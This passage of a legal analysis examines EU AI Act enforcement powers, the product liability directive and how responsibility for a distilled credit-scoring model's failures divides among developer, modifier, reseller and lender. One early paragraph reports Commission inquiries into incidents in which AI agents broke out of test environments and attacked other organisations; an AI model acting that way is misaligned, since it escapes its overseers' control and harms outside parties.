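Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

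Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, such as a risk of serious damage to health, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

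The first formal cases may concern OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies in October about incidents in which their AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported that proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information so far and was assessing the replies. Such cases would test how developers assess risk, but would not settle how much developers must tell the firms that build on their models.

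Those firms can complain themselves. Article 89(2), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives "downstream providers" a right to lodge a complaint with reasons.

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that a complaint can concern a developer's failure to supply information. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* asks for supporting evidence where possible and does not accept anonymous complaints, which may deter a small firm that depends on the developer. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the firm before closing them without a fine.

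The software firm might not qualify to complain. The complaint channel is for providers whose system contains another firm's general-purpose model, but the loan product contains the distilled student model instead. The lender does not qualify either, because it does not provide a system.

The Commission could still test the developer's original model on its own initiative and find the language penalty. But the minimum documentation for downstream firms does not have to cover such behaviour, so the developer may not have broken any documentation rule. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models do not extend to the student model.

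### Product liability

The EU's new law on defective products would help the applicant much more, if it covered their loss. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

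Several firms in a chain can count as manufacturers. DataGuidance notes that a firm becomes one by putting its own name on a product, as the reseller did. A firm is also liable if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. A software update can be a substantial modification, and the modified product then counts as newly supplied on the date of the change. The loan product from September 2026 is too old for the directive to cover, but it would be covered if an update in 2027 substantially modified it.

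According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a modifier can escape liability if the damage comes from a part of the product that its change did not affect. A garage that replaced a car's engine could use this defence if the original brakes failed. The defence is much harder to use for a neural network. Even with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged, the output depends on the original and added weights together, so the modifier would struggle to show that the original weights alone caused the damage.

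Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product breached safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

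If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions, but a firm that could not explain its model would struggle to do so.

But the refused applicant probably cannot use any of this. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. A refused loan causes pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without injury or damage to property. According to a recital, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. An applicant who became clinically depressed after a refusal might argue that the illness is covered, but would still have to connect it to a defect in the software.

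If the same four firms had supplied a system for estimating the risks of surgery, an injured patient could use the disclosure rules and presumptions against them. The legal position would differ because of the kind of harm, even if the firms had made exactly the same mistakes.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, although *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes it as still pending. The applicant therefore depends on the GDPR, discrimination law, credit law and national negligence rules.

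The lender cannot recover its own losses under the product liability directive. The article reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* limits compensation to natural persons, which excludes companies.

### Claims between the firms

The lender's claim against the reseller therefore depends mainly on the contract between them. The table traces each failure, assuming that no supplier handles the applicant's data.

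| Failure | Who answers the applicant | Whom an authority could fine | Where the lender's loss could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons | Lender | Lender, if negligent; for a version launched in 2028, also the provider | To the reseller, then the software firm |
| Language penalty | Lender | Lender, if negligent; for a version launched in 2028, also the provider if it failed to check for bias | To the reseller, then the software firm, but probably not the developer |
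| Withheld documents | Lender | Lender, if negligent; for a version launched in 2028, also the reseller | To the reseller, if the contract promised the documents |

The fine-tuning made the scores more accurate, so a contract that promises only accurate scores would not protect the lender against wrong reasons. The lender needs a separate promise about the explanations. Without one, it would have to persuade a court that a credit-scoring product that gives false reasons is not fit for its purpose.

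Many software contracts also cap the supplier's liability, often at a year's fees. Under such a cap, a lender that pays the reseller €60,000 a year and receives a fine as large as Hamburg's €492,000 could recover at most €60,000 and would bear the other €432,000 itself. National law may prevent a firm from passing on a regulator's fine at all.

The language penalty started with the developer, but the software firm probably can't recover anything from the developer because standard open-source licences disclaim warranties and the firm paid nothing for the model. For injuries, by contrast, the product liability directive can make several firms each liable for the full damage, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the others.

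### Making the modifier responsible

The firm that changes a model chooses the change and can compare the versions before anyone relies on the new one. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that such a firm can add capabilities or weaken safeguards, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective. The CCIA makes a related argument, based on who controls the model, when it asks South Korea to treat some of those who modify models as developers.

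This answer works best in the case of the wrong reasons, where the software firm caused the problem and could have found it by changing the named factors and checking the scores. In the case of the language penalty, the modifier would bear the consequences of behaviour that began in someone else's model. That is defensible if a reasonable test could have found the behaviour, but less so if the behaviour was obscure. The answer does not help in the case of the withheld documents, because the reseller modified nothing.

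Williams and colleagues warn that modifiers are numerous, varied and increasing in number, so regulating them directly could be hard to enforce and could discourage innovation. They expect that rules will also be needed to make original developers, as well as modifiers, responsible for reducing the risks of later modification. Their main concern is severe harm such as cyberattacks, but the number of modifiers could make rules about explanations just as hard to enforce.

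### Making the original developer responsible

Barrett and colleagues (2023), in a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley, argue that original developers are better placed than downstream firms to apply many controls. Teichmann gives the example of a language model that reveals personal data from its training set. The developer can change the training or add filters, while a firm that uses the model can do much less. One correction by the developer could also improve thousands of products, and regulators can supervise a few developers more easily than thousands of firms that modify models.

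The language penalty best supports this answer. The developer held the training data and could have tested for the penalty by comparing the model's ratings of the same text with and without typical mistakes. But it did not know about the penalty either, and the software firm could have run much the same test for lending.

The developer had no part in the wrong reasons or the withheld documents. If it had to pay for them, it might stop releasing weights or prohibit the use of its models for credit scoring. Either step would prevent some failures, but withholding weights would also take away the access that lets other firms test a model themselves.

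### Making the deployer responsible

Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, believes that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons for them, according to HmbBfDI's announcement of the credit card fine. The applicant knows who refused the loan, so does not have to trace a supply chain. The lender also chose the product, profits from it and can decline to buy one it cannot explain.

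Letting the applicant hold the lender responsible for giving the wrong reasons gives the lender a motive to test each update. The lender could also test for the language penalty by submitting altered applications. It is partly responsible even for the withheld documents, since it could have refused to sign without them. If every lender refused, the reseller would have to hand over the documents or lose its customers.

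However, a lender may lack both the bargaining power and the information to do this. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe an "accountability horizon" beyond which a firm cannot see who else contributes to a system. The developer may lie beyond the lender's horizon. Fining the lender for the language penalty might encourage more testing, but the lender could not retrain the model to remove the penalty.

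### Dividing responsibility among all the firms

Teichmann would divide responsibility by four principles:

- Control: a firm answers for the parts of the design or use that it controls.
- Foreseeability: a firm answers for harms that it could reasonably anticipate and prevent.
- Benefit: a firm that profits from AI bears a share of the costs, much as a polluter does.
- Capability: a firm takes on the work that it has the skills, resources and access to do.

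For disputed cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and who can fix it. Under this test, the software firm is responsible for the reasons being wrong, and the reseller is responsible for the documents being withheld. The test also covers the reseller without treating it as a modifier, which none of the other answers does directly.

The principles of control, foreseeability and benefit do not identify a single party as responsible for the language penalty. The developer controlled the original training, but the software firm chose to distil the model for lending. The developer could foresee bias in general, while the software firm and the lender could foresee its effect on credit. The software firm and the lender both benefited, and so did the developer if it gains from wider use of its model. Teichmann does not rank the principles, so a court would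 have to decide which matters most.

The principles also do not always match the law that Teichmann uses them to explain. He accepts that a deployer cannot realistically explain the inner workings of a closed model that it uses only through another firm's service. Article 86 still requires the deployer to explain the decision. This rule makes sense because the applicant can reach the deployer, but the four principles do not include whether the applicant can reach a party.

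CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) similarly says responsibility should follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". The same difficulty arises when several firms are well placed to manage different parts of the risk. Shared responsibility also lets each firm blame the others, and the applicant cannot wait for them to settle the dispute.

Lawmakers could separate the applicant's claim from how the firms divide the costs, as they did for injuries in the product liability directive. The lender would answer the applicant's claim, then recover its loss from the firm that controlled the failed step, even if their contract capped that firm's liability. The software firm would pay for losses caused by the incorrect reasons, and the reseller for losses caused by the withheld documents.

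For the language penalty, the software firm should probably pay more than the developer. It sold the model for lending, so it had good reason to check whether an applicant's grammar affected the score. It could have checked by submitting a few hundred applications twice, with and without typical second-language mistakes.
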